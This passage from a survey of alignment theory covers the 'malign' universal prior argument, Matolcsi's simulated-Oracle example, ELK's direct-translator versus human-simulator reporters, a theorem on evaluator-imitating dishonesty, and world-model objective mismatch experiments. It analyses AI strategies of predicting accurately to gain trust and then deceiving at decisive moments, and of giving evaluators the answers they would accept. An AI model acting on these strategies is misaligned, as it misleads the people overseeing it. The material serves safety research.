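Whether a probability is small enough to ignore depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. Suppose a machine has a one in two million chance of killing its operator each day. An agent that ignores anything below one in a million will never buy a safety guard if it considers each day separately, although the risk over 20,000 working days is about 1%. It may buy one if it considers those days together. Similarly, millions of hypotheses might each have a negligible probability but all predict a fire, and their combined probability might not be negligible. The agent could group hypotheses that have the same consequences, but then it has to decide which consequences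 count as the same, and its choices may depend on that decision.

De Blanc also suggests that an agent might not need to consider every computable environment, which would work if someone could say which ones to leave out. An agent that left out the true environment, or one close to it, would lose the guarantee that made the universal prior attractive.

### Agents inside short programs

Unlikely hypotheses might also affect an agent whose utilities are all modest. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that the universal prior is "malign", meaning that agents with their own goals may partly control its predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains the argument with several examples.

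The shortest program that produces an output can be a roundabout one. In a version of Python where programmers had to type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks, the shortest way to write almost any program would be to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and run it with a single command. The universal prior favors short programs regardless of how long they run. To predict what a person will type next, a program could therefore simulate the person, the whole universe, or a different universe where somebody simulates ours.

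Some very simple universes may contain intelligent life. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a few rules, and it can produce complex patterns. Xu estimates that it takes perhaps 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000, to specify its rules, a starting pattern from which intelligence could evolve, and a method for reading off an output. By comparison, Xu guesses that someone using the universal prior for an important decision has at least a million bytes of data.

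Agents in such a universe could work out that its laws are simple, and therefore that its behaviour has some weight in other people's universal priors. The program that contains them reads its output from somewhere, such as a particular cell at regular intervals. The agents don't know which cell, but they can look for places that are easy to specify and then control what happens in them. They could output accurate predictions of what someone in our universe will observe, so that the program keeps its weight. When that person faces an important decision, the agents could change the prediction to get the outcome they want.

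The change of behaviour does not make the program longer, because nobody has to write "predict accurately, then deceive" into the code. The code contains only the laws and starting conditions that produced the agents, and the agents adopt that plan because of their goals.

Whether such a program matters depends on how its weight compares with that of a program that simply describes our universe and the person's sensors. Both weights are tiny, but only their ratio affects the posterior. The agents' possible advantage comes from concentrating on observers worth influencing. Xu guesses that they would care about only one universe in a million to a billion, and perhaps one decision in a thousand. At the upper end, this saves them about 40 bits compared with describing an arbitrary observer. The other numbers in this comparison are invented:

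| Bits needed | Honest program | Program with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Specifying the agents' output channel | 0 | 20 |
| Picking out this observer | 300 | 260 |
| Total | 1,300 | 1,280 |

The 260 bits represent the small share of their output that the agents devote to this observer, not part of the code. In this example, the agents' program has about a million times the weight of the honest one. If their output channel took 60 bits to specify, the honest program would instead have about a million times the weight of the agents' program. Nobody can estimate any of these quantities to within 40 bits, so the argument establishes little more than that the agents' program could outweigh the honest one.

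The bound on prediction errors does not rule out this kind of interference. If the true program is 1,300 bits long, a universal predictor may make up to about 1,800 mistakes, and the agents might need only one. They would lose weight for a false prediction about something the person then observes. But they could lose no weight for a false warning about an action if the warning stops the person from ever trying it, as with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior.

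### Objections to Christiano's argument

One objection is that the simplest output channels start at the beginning of time, before life has evolved to control them. According to Xu, Christiano replies that honest programs have the same difficulty. A program that predicts someone's typing also has to specify when and where to start reading.

The agents would also need a lot of computing power to study other universes, and they might prefer to use it elsewhere. Xu answers that the amount needed is largely fixed, while the agents could influence a vast number of universes. This is plausible for a civilisation with ample resources, but only if it doesn't need to reproduce the history of each universe it targets in great detail.

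Civilisations with different goals might cancel each other out, but the simplest may dominate for any particular machine because weights fall exponentially with complexity. Xu suggests that if a hundred civilisations had equal weight, each could try to exert influence with a probability of 1%. Each would then get a hundredth of the available resources on average, which might still be worthwhile.

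One proposed defence is to use very precise historical data to choose the machine that defines the prior. Agents elsewhere would have to simulate that history to know which machine to target, and most might give up. Another defence is to use the speed prior, which would penalise programs that run long enough for life to evolve. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, replies that even a fast program may save time by using slower programs inside it, and those could contain agents.

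In a review of Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, argues that the problem can also arise with priors other than the universal prior. It needs a preference for simple explanations, enough intelligence to reason about which civilisations might exist, and hypotheses that refer directly to the agent's own observations. An agent with such hypotheses has to explain why it receives this data rather than what it would observe from somewhere else. "Someone is simulating me" may explain that in fewer bits than the laws of physics plus a description of where the agent is. On this account, speed priors and neural networks could have the same weakness, and a good defence would change what the hypotheses are about.

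### The Oracle and the simulators

*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) makes the argument without the universal prior. In its example, humanity has built an Oracle, an AI that honestly predicts what people will observe. During a crisis with an alien civilisation, people ask the Oracle how likely their president is to approve of the outcome in ten years if they go to war, and how likely if they give in to the aliens' demands.

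By ordinary reasoning, war would be more likely to satisfy the president. But the Oracle reasons that simulating an Oracle at such a moment takes few resources, so there may be millions of simulated Oracles for every real one. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation run by someone who wants to influence real Oracles. It also estimates that the aliens' values are more common among possible simulators than human values. Simulators with the aliens' values would show it an approving president if it recommended giving in. It therefore predicts that the president will approve of giving in and recommends it, and people in the real world follow its advice.

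Suppose there are a million simulations for each real case. In reality the president would approve of war 90% of the time and of giving in 20% of the time, while the simulators always reward giving in and punish war. The Oracle then puts the chance of approval at less than one in a million for war and nearly 100% for giving in. These forecasts can be accurate averages over all the Oracles in its position and still lead to disaster in the real case.

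Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was to ask for probabilities instead of expected values. If the real decision is $S$ times as important as a simulated one, the value of war is proportional to $0.9S$ and the value of giving in is proportional to $0.2S+1{,}000{,}000$. War is better if $S$ is more than about 1.4 million. A real decision might affect whole galaxies while a simulated one affects a few people for a short time, so $S$ could easily be that large.

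The simulators exploit people who don't multiply probabilities by stakes. Doing so is the remedy, but it is also what Pascal's mugger exploits. If an agent's utility is unbounded, the simulators can use the mugger's method and promise enormous rewards outside the simulation. Matolcsi regards some such offers as fair deals that a civilisation should consider, but an agent with unbounded utility would have no sensible way to choose among them.

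People also disagree about how much the Oracle could work out. One of Matolcsi's readers doubts that any amount of computing power would reveal what simulators want, since almost every goal gives a reason to gain influence. Matolcsi expects a superintelligent AI to learn at least something about the distribution of their goals, and thinks this is enough for the argument. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that expected values also depend on a prior over worlds. He thinks choosing that prior is partly like ethics, a view similar to the caring reading.

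If the universe is infinite, counting real and simulated Oracles no longer works, because there may be infinitely many of each. One alternative is to weight them by description length, as the universal prior does. The simulators then don't need to run many copies, because they can run one in a place with a very short description. Matolcsi doubts that any of this matters in practice in the near future.

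### Wyeth's change of mind

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth, who worked with Hutter on utility functions for AIXI, explains what was wrong with his earlier reason for rejecting the argument. He had thought that if the universal prior gives a simulation significant weight, then perhaps we should too, in which case there is no attack.

The universal prior doesn't assume that its data come from sensors attached to a computer. Under this prior, they could also come from inside a star or from a random dust cloud. We know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it, but the prior requires extra bits to describe this fact. A hypothesis about simulators who are interested only in decision-makers already implies part of that description, so it doesn't need extra bits for that part. The prior may therefore assign the simulator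 hypothesis a higher probability than we should.

Wyeth, who calls the real world Predictoria and the simulators' world Adversaria, quotes a comparison by Wei Dai. Suppose both worlds have the same laws of physics and differ only in their starting conditions. Describing Predictoria and the location of the predictor then takes roughly as many bits as describing Adversaria and the location of one simulation. If Adversaria runs a trillion simulations, together they have about a trillion times the weight of the original, an advantage of 40 bits. The comparison assumes that civilisations like Predictoria fairly often develop into ones like Adversaria.

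The absence of supernatural events may not count as evidence against this hypothesis. Dai suggests that the simulators could stop each simulation some time after interfering with it, then start another from a copy in which nothing has yet gone wrong. Many simulations would then always match the real world's history so far.

Wyeth replies that a full hypothesis also has to specify when the interference happens. At most about two million moments can have descriptions of 20 bits or fewer, so such moments must become rare over time, and Predictoria should eventually learn that it is not in this kind of simulation. But the complexity of a moment grows very slowly with time, so fear of Adversaria could affect Predictoria's decisions, especially the important ones, for many years.

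Wyeth still has many reservations. Adversaria has to be simple, yet intelligent life must evolve there without being written into the program, and soon enough that specifying the time doesn't take too many bits. Its inhabitants have to care a great deal about other mathematically possible universes, which Wyeth suspects may be a philosophical mistake. They need enormous computing power, and may have to coordinate with rivals they cannot fully simulate. Predictoria has to be computable and preferably simple, and must somehow reason about Adversaria in enough detail to know what its inhabitants want.

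Even if all these conditions hold, Wyeth does not think Adversaria would start far ahead of the alternatives. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". Any actual machine would also have to use an approximation, and the argument may or may not apply to it.

In the discussion, one of Wyeth's readers proposes considering only programs below a certain length and running time. The usual error bound then holds against every predictor within those limits. Another reader replies that the time limit would exclude a full simulation of our universe, so the method would have to rely on whatever shortcut predicts well, and one shortcut might be another predictor with its own goals. The first reader doesn't mind, as long as the predictions are good. That standard is reasonable for weather forecasts, but less reassuring when one bad prediction could lead to an irreversible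 outcome.

### What each result requires

| Result | What it requires of the prior | What it requires of the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence in de Blanc's 2007 theorem | Positive weight on every computable hypothesis that fits the data, with a computable lower limit | Unbounded, with a computable lower limit on its size |
| Divergence in the button example | A simplicity prior, or one whose weights fall no faster | Unbounded |
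| Pascal's mugging | A simplicity prior, or another that barely penalises large numbers | Unbounded, or with a very high bound |
| Christiano's argument | A simplicity prior over hypotheses about the agent's own observations | Nothing |
| Matolcsi's Oracle | Belief in many simulations of the same decision | Nothing, if people act on probabilities alone |

De Blanc's theorem doesn't depend on the prior favoring simplicity. Expected utility would still diverge if a designer reordered the list of programs by any computable rule and made the weights fall much faster than program length requires. The simplicity prior matters more in Christiano's argument, because the agents gain influence only if their universe has a short description compared with the honest alternatives.

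A low bound on utility stops both the divergence and the mugging. It doesn't prevent false forecasts, so agents inside a short program could still persuade the tank's owner to leave it empty, even when the most anyone can lose is 3.

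## Does preferring simple explanations recover the intended goal?

AIXI and the agent with the hidden tank both receive their objectives from a designer. Many designers would rather have an agent learn its objective from people, by watching what they do or asking them to judge its answers. The agent's hypotheses are then explanations of people's behaviour, and a simplicity prior favours the shortest ones that fit. But explanations that fit equally well can attribute completely different goals to people.

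### Planners and rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward from behaviour. Most methods assume that people choose the best action apart from random slips, so they can misread people's systematic mistakes as preferences. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an agent could learn the mistakes and the preferences together, guided only by a simplicity prior.

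Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person in two parts. The reward $R$ gives a number to each action in each situation. The planner $p$ turns a reward into behaviour, and includes the person's skill, biases and limits on thinking. The person's policy $\pi$ specifies an action for every situation, and a planner and a reward fit the person if $p(R) = \pi$. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer cannot help.

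Suppose someone eats in a canteen and takes either fruit or cake. They would rather eat fruit, but they always take cake when they can see it, which happens one day in five. On other days the cake is in a cupboard, and they take fruit. At least five pairs produce this behaviour:

| Pair | What the planner does | Rewards for fruit and cake, cake hidden | Rewards for fruit and cake, cake in sight | How often an assistant would serve fruit |
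|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Takes the higher reward, but takes cake if it is in sight | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Always |
| Perfect planner | Takes the higher reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 80% of days |
| Indifferent planner | Takes fruit if the cake is hidden and cake if not, whatever the rewards | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Any share |
| Perfect minimiser | Takes the lower reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | 20% of days |
| Intended, negated | Takes the lower reward, but takes cake if it is in sight | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Never |

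The last column describes an assistant that chooses the person's lunch and maximises the inferred reward without mistakes. It copies the person's lapses if it infers the perfect planner, but if it infers the perfect minimiser, it does the opposite of whatever the person would have done.

The three middle pairs, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, can be constructed for any policy. The perfect planner's reward is 1 for what the person did and 0 for everything else. The indifferent planner ignores its reward, so the reward can be zero everywhere. The perfect minimiser reverses the signs of both the perfect planner and its reward, and the two reversals cancel, leaving the policy unchanged.

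An assistant cannot avoid the risk of loss by choosing a cautious policy. For any reward $R$, a policy's loss under $R$ and its loss under $-R$ add up to the gap between the best and worst policies, so at least one of the losses is half the gap or more. Serving fruit or cake at random makes the loss exactly half the gap, whichever food the person prefers.

### Why the degenerate pairs are short

Suppose the shortest pair that fits the person is a billion bits long. Running its planner on its reward produces the policy, so the policy needs hardly more than a billion bits. A short addition turns a program for the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the perfect planner, the addition is an instruction to give a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does, plus a rule for picking the highest reward. If each addition takes at most 50 bits, none of the degenerate pairs is more than 50 bits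 longer than the shortest pair. The negated version of the intended pair is just as easy to build, because it needs only two minus signs.

The argument requires a language in which these additions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in a contrived language, the intended pair could have the code "0" and all other pairs could have extremely long codes.

Two pairs can be close in length and still differ greatly in weight. Under a universal prior, a 50-bit difference in length changes the weight by a factor of about $10^{15}$, so the intended pair could still dominate if it were the shortest. The result therefore also depends on Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that any pair people would find reasonable is well above the minimum length.

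The paper's main argument for the conjecture is that a reasonable pair has to specify which parts of a person's behaviour are mistakes, and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes this behaviour but not the judgement that it is a bias. People also disagree about such judgements. American and Indian participants in a 1984 study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people change their minds about which choice in a puzzle is rational. A reasonable pair therefore contains information about the person judging as well as the person being judged.

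This is suggestive but not conclusive, because it shows only that the intended pair is complicated. The conjecture requires the pair to be more complicated than the shortest way of generating the behaviour, which may also be very complicated. If brains worked by feeding one reward into one planner, the intended pair might be the shortest. That seems unlikely for an evolved brain with many interacting parts, and even if it were true, the brain's division into planner and reward might not be the one people would endorse.

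The same construction works in physics, where a theory could list every event in history as an initial condition and add a law that does nothing. Physicists who only want predictions can accept rival theories that predict the same events. But an assistant keeps the reward and replaces the planner with a better one, so it needs the division between planner and reward to be right.

Neither penalising running time nor requiring a simple reward removes the degenerate pairs. The indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy it copies, and no reward is simpler than one that is zero everywhere.

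### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an agent needs normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about people's rewards or planners that observation alone cannot supply. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share some such assumptions.

Even complete knowledge of how an agent works may not be enough to identify its goal. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes a simple agent that presses one button until an outsider operates a switch, and then presses another. The switch could be the equivalent of coercive brain surgery, free the agent from an annoying obligation, or change what it enjoys. The agent's full program fits all three descriptions.

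Seeing an agent's internal steps can sometimes help identify its reward. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand and calls. She may want the money and have judged her odds from the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the better hand. These two rewards are exact opposites. Seeing how she estimated her odds would reveal which reward she has, but only to an observer who knew what each step in her reasoning referred to, which is the pointers problem again.

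One of Armstrong's readers thinks a few obvious constraints would be enough. If someone picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, we have good reason to reject any reward that scores the stabbing higher. Armstrong replies that any particular wrong reward is easy to exclude, but many others, simpler than the right one, would remain. Excluding them all would take about as much information as defining the right reward by hand. The reader is content to make harmful rewards rarer. That may be enough for an assistant with modest powers, but it is less reassuring for one that searches hard for whatever scores well under its inferred reward.

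### Assuming that people are competent

*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 proposal, adds one such assumption to the simplicity prior. An AI would first learn a world model, find the policy of a particular person within it, and then look for a utility function that is both simple and well served by that policy. The proposal measures the person's intelligence, relative to a utility function $U$, by how rarely a random policy $\pi'$ would do at least as well:

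$$g(\pi, U) = \log_2 \frac{1}{\Pr\big[EU(\pi') \ge EU(\pi)\big]}$$

Each halving of that probability adds one bit. In the simplest version, these bits count in favour of a utility function exactly as much as the bits of its description count against it:

$$P(U \mid \pi) \propto 2^{-\ell(U)}\; 2^{\,g(\pi, U)}$$

This deals well with two of the degenerate pairs. If the utility is zero everywhere, every random policy does as well as the person, so the bonus is zero. The bonus is also zero for the perfect minimiser, because the person then has the worst possible policy.

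The perfect planner is harder to exclude. Suppose the canteen presents 20 equally important situations, with cake in sight in four of them, and a random policy picks fruit or cake with equal chance in each. If the person's goal is fruit, they succeed in 16 situations, which earns a bonus of 7.4 bits. If their goal is whatever they actually did, they succeed in all 20 and the bonus is 20 bits. The second goal has a longer description because it includes the clause "except when cake is in sight". Suppose the clause takes 30 bits:

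| Situations | Bonus for "fruit" | Bonus for "whatever the person did" | Extra bits to describe the second goal | Favoured goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.4 | 20 | 30 | Fruit |
| 100 | 30.7 | 100 | 30 | Whatever the person did |

The bonus grows with the number of situations, but the clause stays the same length. The distortion is therefore systematic, and the AI treats the lapse as a preference more confidently as it gets more data about the person. Random slips cause less trouble than a bias because they don't follow a rule with a short description. Listing 20 arbitrary exceptions among 100 situations takes about 69 bits, which cancels almost all of the gain.

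*Finding Goals in the World Model* predicts the opposite, that lower intelligence will explain people's irrationality better than strange exceptions in their utility functions. It says equal weighting is probably wrong, though, and suggests tuning the balance on simpler agents and treating very high intelligence as less likely, since people are capable but not perfect. This last change could solve the problem in the canteen example. If the AI assumed that people get what they want about 80% of the time, "fruit" would fit and "whatever the person did" would not.

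But nobody could work out that figure from a record of lunches. The proposal therefore has to assume that people are good at pursuing what they want, and it needs some idea of how good. When a reader raised Armstrong's result, one of the proposers answered that the preference for intelligent agents avoids it. That reply mostly agrees with Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion, because the preference is a normative assumption.

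The proposers themselves worry that people may turn out to have low intelligence relative to any utility function they would endorse. They also worry that the search might pick out a chess program or a thermostat-like device instead of the person, since those have simple goals and pursue them well. They add that if the world model's ontology is very different from ours, a preference for simplicity within it may favour very odd goals.

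### Translating beliefs or imitating people

If an AI honestly reported what it believed about the consequences of its plans, people could judge those consequences by their own values, and the AI would need to infer much less about what they want. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes how a simplicity prior could undermine this approach too.

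In their example, an AI guards a diamond. A predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and the AI chooses a plan whose forecast looks good to people. A plan that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake would look as good as one that protects it. However, a predictor that correctly forecasts the result of the swap probably represents the swap somewhere in its internal state. Engineers therefore attach a reporter, a network that reads this state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on cases simple enough that people are sure of the answer.

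Two different reporters would do equally well in training. A direct translator answers questions by converting the predictor's own variables into human terms. A human simulator uses only the plan and the forecast video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer. The two agree whenever people can tell what happened. After an undetectable theft, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is still there.

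More training data of the same kind cannot separate the two, so which one is learned depends on the prior. If people make predictable mistakes in the training data, the simulator even fits the data better, because it reproduces those mistakes. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* adds that a human simulator need not want to please people. Reasoning about the video from scratch may just be simpler than finding the answer inside the predictor.

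The translator can be simpler than the simulator because it needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, while the simulator needs an entire model of how people think. But those definitions get longer as the predictor's ontology becomes more foreign, and the model of people doesn't. Suppose a simulator takes 10 million bits. If the predictor represents ordinary objects, a translator might take 10,000. If the predictor represents physical fields, and "diamond" has to be built up through atoms and molecules, a translator might take 20 million, and a simplicity prior would choose the simulator. Christiano and colleagues admit that the example with layers of physics is not very realistic. They worry more about networks whose internal workings match no human concepts at all, and think that translation may already be complex for existing networks.

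Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalizing computing time. The predictor has already worked out what happened, so a translator can look up the result, while a simulator has to repeat the reasoning a person would go through. This advantage disappears if the training questions are so easy that the reasoning takes little computation, or if the predictor is so large that looking anything up takes a lot. They leave open whether a well-chosen set of hard questions would make the translator faster.

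Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator ignores most of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter can earn this reward without translating, by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories a person would consider consistent with the video. Its answers vary a great deal without conveying what the predictor believes, and this method is still simpler than translation whenever the human simulator is much simpler than translation.

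### An impossibility theorem for honest answers

In June 2026 a general version of the problem received a proof. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, first define honesty. When someone asks about a variable $Y$, an agent with observations $o$ is honest if its answer $y$ is the value it considers most probable:

$$P_A(Y = y \mid o) \ge P_A(Y = \hat y \mid o) \quad \text{for every } \hat y$$

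The subscript $A$ marks the agent's own beliefs. An answer is truthful if it is correct. A football referee who makes a wrong call because he trusts a mistaken linesman is honest but not truthful.

An honest answer in this sense can still be a poor guide to action. An agent that puts the chance of an empty tank at 0.4 would honestly answer "full", even though filling the tank is the better choice whenever that chance is above 1/3.

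Friedl and colleagues first show that if an agent's observations determine the answer and the agent is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Trainers who can recognise the truth can therefore encourage honesty by rewarding correct answers.

Trainers who make predictable mistakes encourage an AI to say what they would say rather than what it believes. Suppose an engineer checks an AI's verdicts on pieces of code and always misses a certain kind of bug. An AI that reports such a bug gets no reward, and one that calls the code correct gets full reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that every agent with optimal performance then gives the answer the evaluator would give, even when it believes something different. Similarly, a judge who likes long answers could teach an AI to cater to that preference. Unpredictable errors need not have this effect. If the engineer is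 wrong at random 10% of the time, the honest answer still earns the reward 90% of the time.

The impossibility theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. During training, "give the true answer" and "give the answer the evaluator would accept" have the same optimal policies. An agent that skilfully pursues the second goal everywhere is therefore optimal in training. If the training method might produce any agent that is optimal in training, it might produce this one, which will answer dishonestly in some situation where the evaluator would be wrong.

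The proof is short mainly because Friedl and colleagues assume that the training method does not favour any of the agents that perform optimally in training over the others. Real training does favour some agents over others. A bias towards simple reporters would favour honesty if direct translation were simpler than simulating a human, and imitation if the human simulator were simpler. The theorem shows that dishonest agents are possible under its assumptions, but not how likely they are.

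The result also assumes that the agent and the developers share the same variables, and that every question refers clearly to one of them. This makes the result stronger, because even an agent that thinks entirely in human concepts could learn to imitate its evaluator. If the agent lacked the variable a question refers to, it would be unclear what an honest answer was.

The theorem leaves developers several options. They could extend training to the situations where evaluators currently go wrong, provided they have some other way to learn the truth there. They could also look for a training method that reliably favours honest agents over equally successful imitators. The theorem covers only feedback that depends on the agent's behaviour, so Friedl and colleagues also suggest feedback from interpretability, the study of what a network's internal variables represent. A tool that read beliefs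 directly could separate an honest agent from an imitator that gives the same answers. But researchers would probably have to test the tool on beliefs they could check themselves, and in those cases a tool that instead detected what the agent expects people to believe would give the same readings.

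## Do better predictions make a world model better for a task?

Checking whether a world model helps an agent is easier than checking whether an AI's answers match its beliefs. Researchers give the same planner several models and measure how well each one predicts and how much reward the planner earns with it. If the planner earns the most reward with the models that predict best, then training on prediction helps the agent achieve its goal, even though the training doesn't use that goal.

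Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, ran the tests that gave the problem its name. They used two simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart, and making a two-legged "half cheetah" run. A network learned to predict the next state $s'$ from the current state $s$ and action $a$ by maximising the log-likelihood of the recorded steps:

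$$\sum_i \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)$$

A planner then searched for the actions with the highest predicted reward. Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models for the cart and 2,400 for the cheetah, and measured each model's likelihood on several datasets. Models with higher likelihoods on recordings of expert performance tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear trend for data spread across the whole range of possible states. Likelihood was therefore a better guide to reward when the test data came from situations that mattered for the task.

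They also took a cart model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for small changes that would lower its reward, heavily penalizing any drop in likelihood. They changed only the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, and the reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. The plans from the two models looked much alike except at one moment, when a small difference in prediction changed the action. Likelihood is an average over all the data, so an error at one decisive moment barely affects it. Ordinary training doesn't search for harmful errors, so this test shows how much reward a model can lose while its likelihood stays high, but not how often that happens.

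As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues weighted training examples less the farther they were from an expert's path. This helped when there was little data, but made results more variable when there was a lot. Models trained only on examples very close to the expert's path did worse, because the planner sometimes strayed into situations the model had not learned to predict. The method also requires knowing a good path in advance, which is usually what the agent is trying to find.

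### How a Dreamer-type model learns

A model that learns from camera images has to find its own variables. DreamerV3, a widely used system, is a recurrent state-space model like the one in Kwon and colleagues' driving study, with a memory $h_t$ and a latent state $z_t$. Ideally, training would maximise the probability of the recorded images and rewards, given the actions. *Contrastive World Models* (Li, 2026) explains that this would require summing over every possible sequence of latent states, which is too many to compute. But because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, training can instead estimate and raise a lower limit on the log-probability.

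Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026), in *STARWM*, set out DreamerV3's version as a loss, which training makes as small as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[-\ln p(o_t \mid h_t,z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t,z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid h_t,z_t) + \beta\, D\big(q(z_t \mid h_t,o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big)\big]$$

The first term is the image loss, which is high when the model cannot reconstruct the image $o_t$ from its latent state. The next two terms are the corresponding losses for the reward $r_t$ and for $c_t$, which records whether the episode continues. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior and the learned prior over latent states. The agent then learns its policy from sequences that the prior generates without images, so any information the prior fails to carry forward is missing from the agent's training data.

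The image term covers far more numbers than the others. A 64-by-64-pixel image with three colour values per pixel contains 12,288 numbers, while the reward is a single number. Suppose a ball covers nine of the 4,096 pixels, and leaving it out adds 0.25 to the squared error of each of its colour values. Reducing the average squared error in the rest of the image by 0.00055 would lower the loss as much as drawing the ball. Representing the ball can also lower the reward term of the loss, but only where the ball affects the reward.

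### Moving backgrounds

Li trained a Dreamer agent on three tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies that agents learn to move. The agent made no significant progress on any task when natural videos played in the background. Li's alternative removes the image loss and trains the latent state to pick out the true future image from other images, given the actions in between. The agent trained this way did substantially better on every task.

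Removing the image loss was not enough. Another method in Li's comparison predicted a summary of the future image instead of its pixels, and it failed even when the only distraction was a few bouncing coloured balls. All three methods predicted reward in the same way, so none had a loss more closely fitted to the goal than the others. The successful method did better because of what else it predicted.

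Islam and Huber (2026), in *TaskSense*, kept the image loss but restricted it to part of the image. Their model lays an 8-by-8 grid of learned weights over each image and has to redraw only what the weights let through. An extra loss rewards it for working out which action the agent took from the change between frames, which draws the weights towards things the agent moves. They ran DreamerV3 and TaskSense five times on each of six tasks, first on clean backgrounds and then with a new background picture at every step. The maximum score is 1,000:

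| Task | DreamerV3, clean | TaskSense, clean | DreamerV3, distracting | TaskSense, distracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 849 | 865 | 125 | 140 |
| Cheetah Run | 885 | 755 | 267 | 402 |
| Hopper Hop | 266 | 221 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Walker Stand | 977 | 977 | 966 | 972 |
| Walker Walk | 963 | 959 | 738 | 894 |
| Walker Run | 724 | 474 | 286 | 531 |
| Mean | 777 | 708 | 397 | 490 |

The distracting backgrounds halved DreamerV3's average score, although they made almost no difference when the walker only had to stand. TaskSense did better than DreamerV3 on all six tasks with these backgrounds, but both systems did very badly on two of them. Islam and Huber describe the systems as matched on clean backgrounds, which overstates TaskSense's performance, since it scored a third lower than DreamerV3 on Walker Run.

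Their further tests also cast doubt on whether the image loss is the main problem. Making TaskSense redraw the whole image again lowered performance on two distracting tasks only a little. Removing the action loss lowered it much more, as did removing the randomness in the weights, which hides different parts of the image at different times during training. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from practice with incomplete images.

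Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues examined what the latent state stores, using an environment in which a shape appears on random video backgrounds. The agent's actions change the shape's form, size and colour, while its position jumps at random. DreamerV3 stored the position almost exactly, although a random position is useless for predicting the next one. Probes could read the form from the latent state at first, but could largely no longer do so after 15 steps of imagination. Obstacles faded similarly in Kwon and colleagues' driving model. Zhang and colleagues' alternative, STARWM, uses attention to send the relevant regions to the latent state, and handles the background in a separate part of the network that is not used in imagination. It kept the form, size and colour almost perfectly and discarded most of the information about position.

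Moving backgrounds cause similar trouble for latent action models, which learn from videos with no record of anyone's actions. One network compares two frames and summarises the change as a latent action. Another predicts the second frame from the first frame and the latent action. A small set of labelled examples later links the latent actions to real ones. *Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) tested LAPO, a standard method of this kind, on four tasks with moving backgrounds, a moving camera and changing colours. LAPO's return fell from 24% of an expert's to 8%, because much of what the latent actions described was change the agent had not caused.

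Fechner and colleagues then counted prediction errors only on the pixels of the agent's body. The return under distraction rose to 38% with exact outlines from the simulator, and was 36% with outlines from an off-the-shelf segmentation program. A method that had seen 128,000 true actions during training reached 57%. The outlines also raised the return on clean backgrounds from 24% to 51%, so the ordinary loss had been wasting model capacity there too. Someone still has to identify the agent for the segmentation program by drawing a box around it in the first frame.

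### Objects the agent doesn't control

A loss that favours whatever the agent moves can neglect a target or a loose ball. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues tested this on Reacher, where an arm has to touch a fixed target, and on a task where the agent swings a ball into a cup. In its basic form, STARWM directs its attention without using the reward. It looks for things that the agent's actions change, and for things that stay the same within an episode but differ between episodes. A second version also uses reward prediction:

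| Task | Background | Attention without reward | Attention with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | Random frames | 690 | 657 |
| Reacher | Continuous video | 391 | 789 |
| Ball in cup | Random frames | 98 | 303 |
| Ball in cup | Continuous video | 114 | 304 |

The target stays still within an episode, so the basic version kept it when the background was random. A continuous video is also consistent within an episode, and it displaced the target. The ball moves constantly and is not directly controlled, so the basic version lost it against both backgrounds. The observations alone could not show that the ball mattered, but the reward did. This result is the best evidence in these experiments for fitting a model to its goal.

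Even with the reward, a score of about 300 is poor, and the ball's small size may be part of the reason. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues warn that STARWM's 8-by-8 attention grid can be too coarse for tiny objects. On a 64-by-64 image, each cell would cover 64 pixels, so a nine-pixel ball would fill only a seventh of one. A finer grid might help more than a better loss. Most of these experiments varied the background rather than the object's size, so they are weaker evidence about small objects than about distractions.

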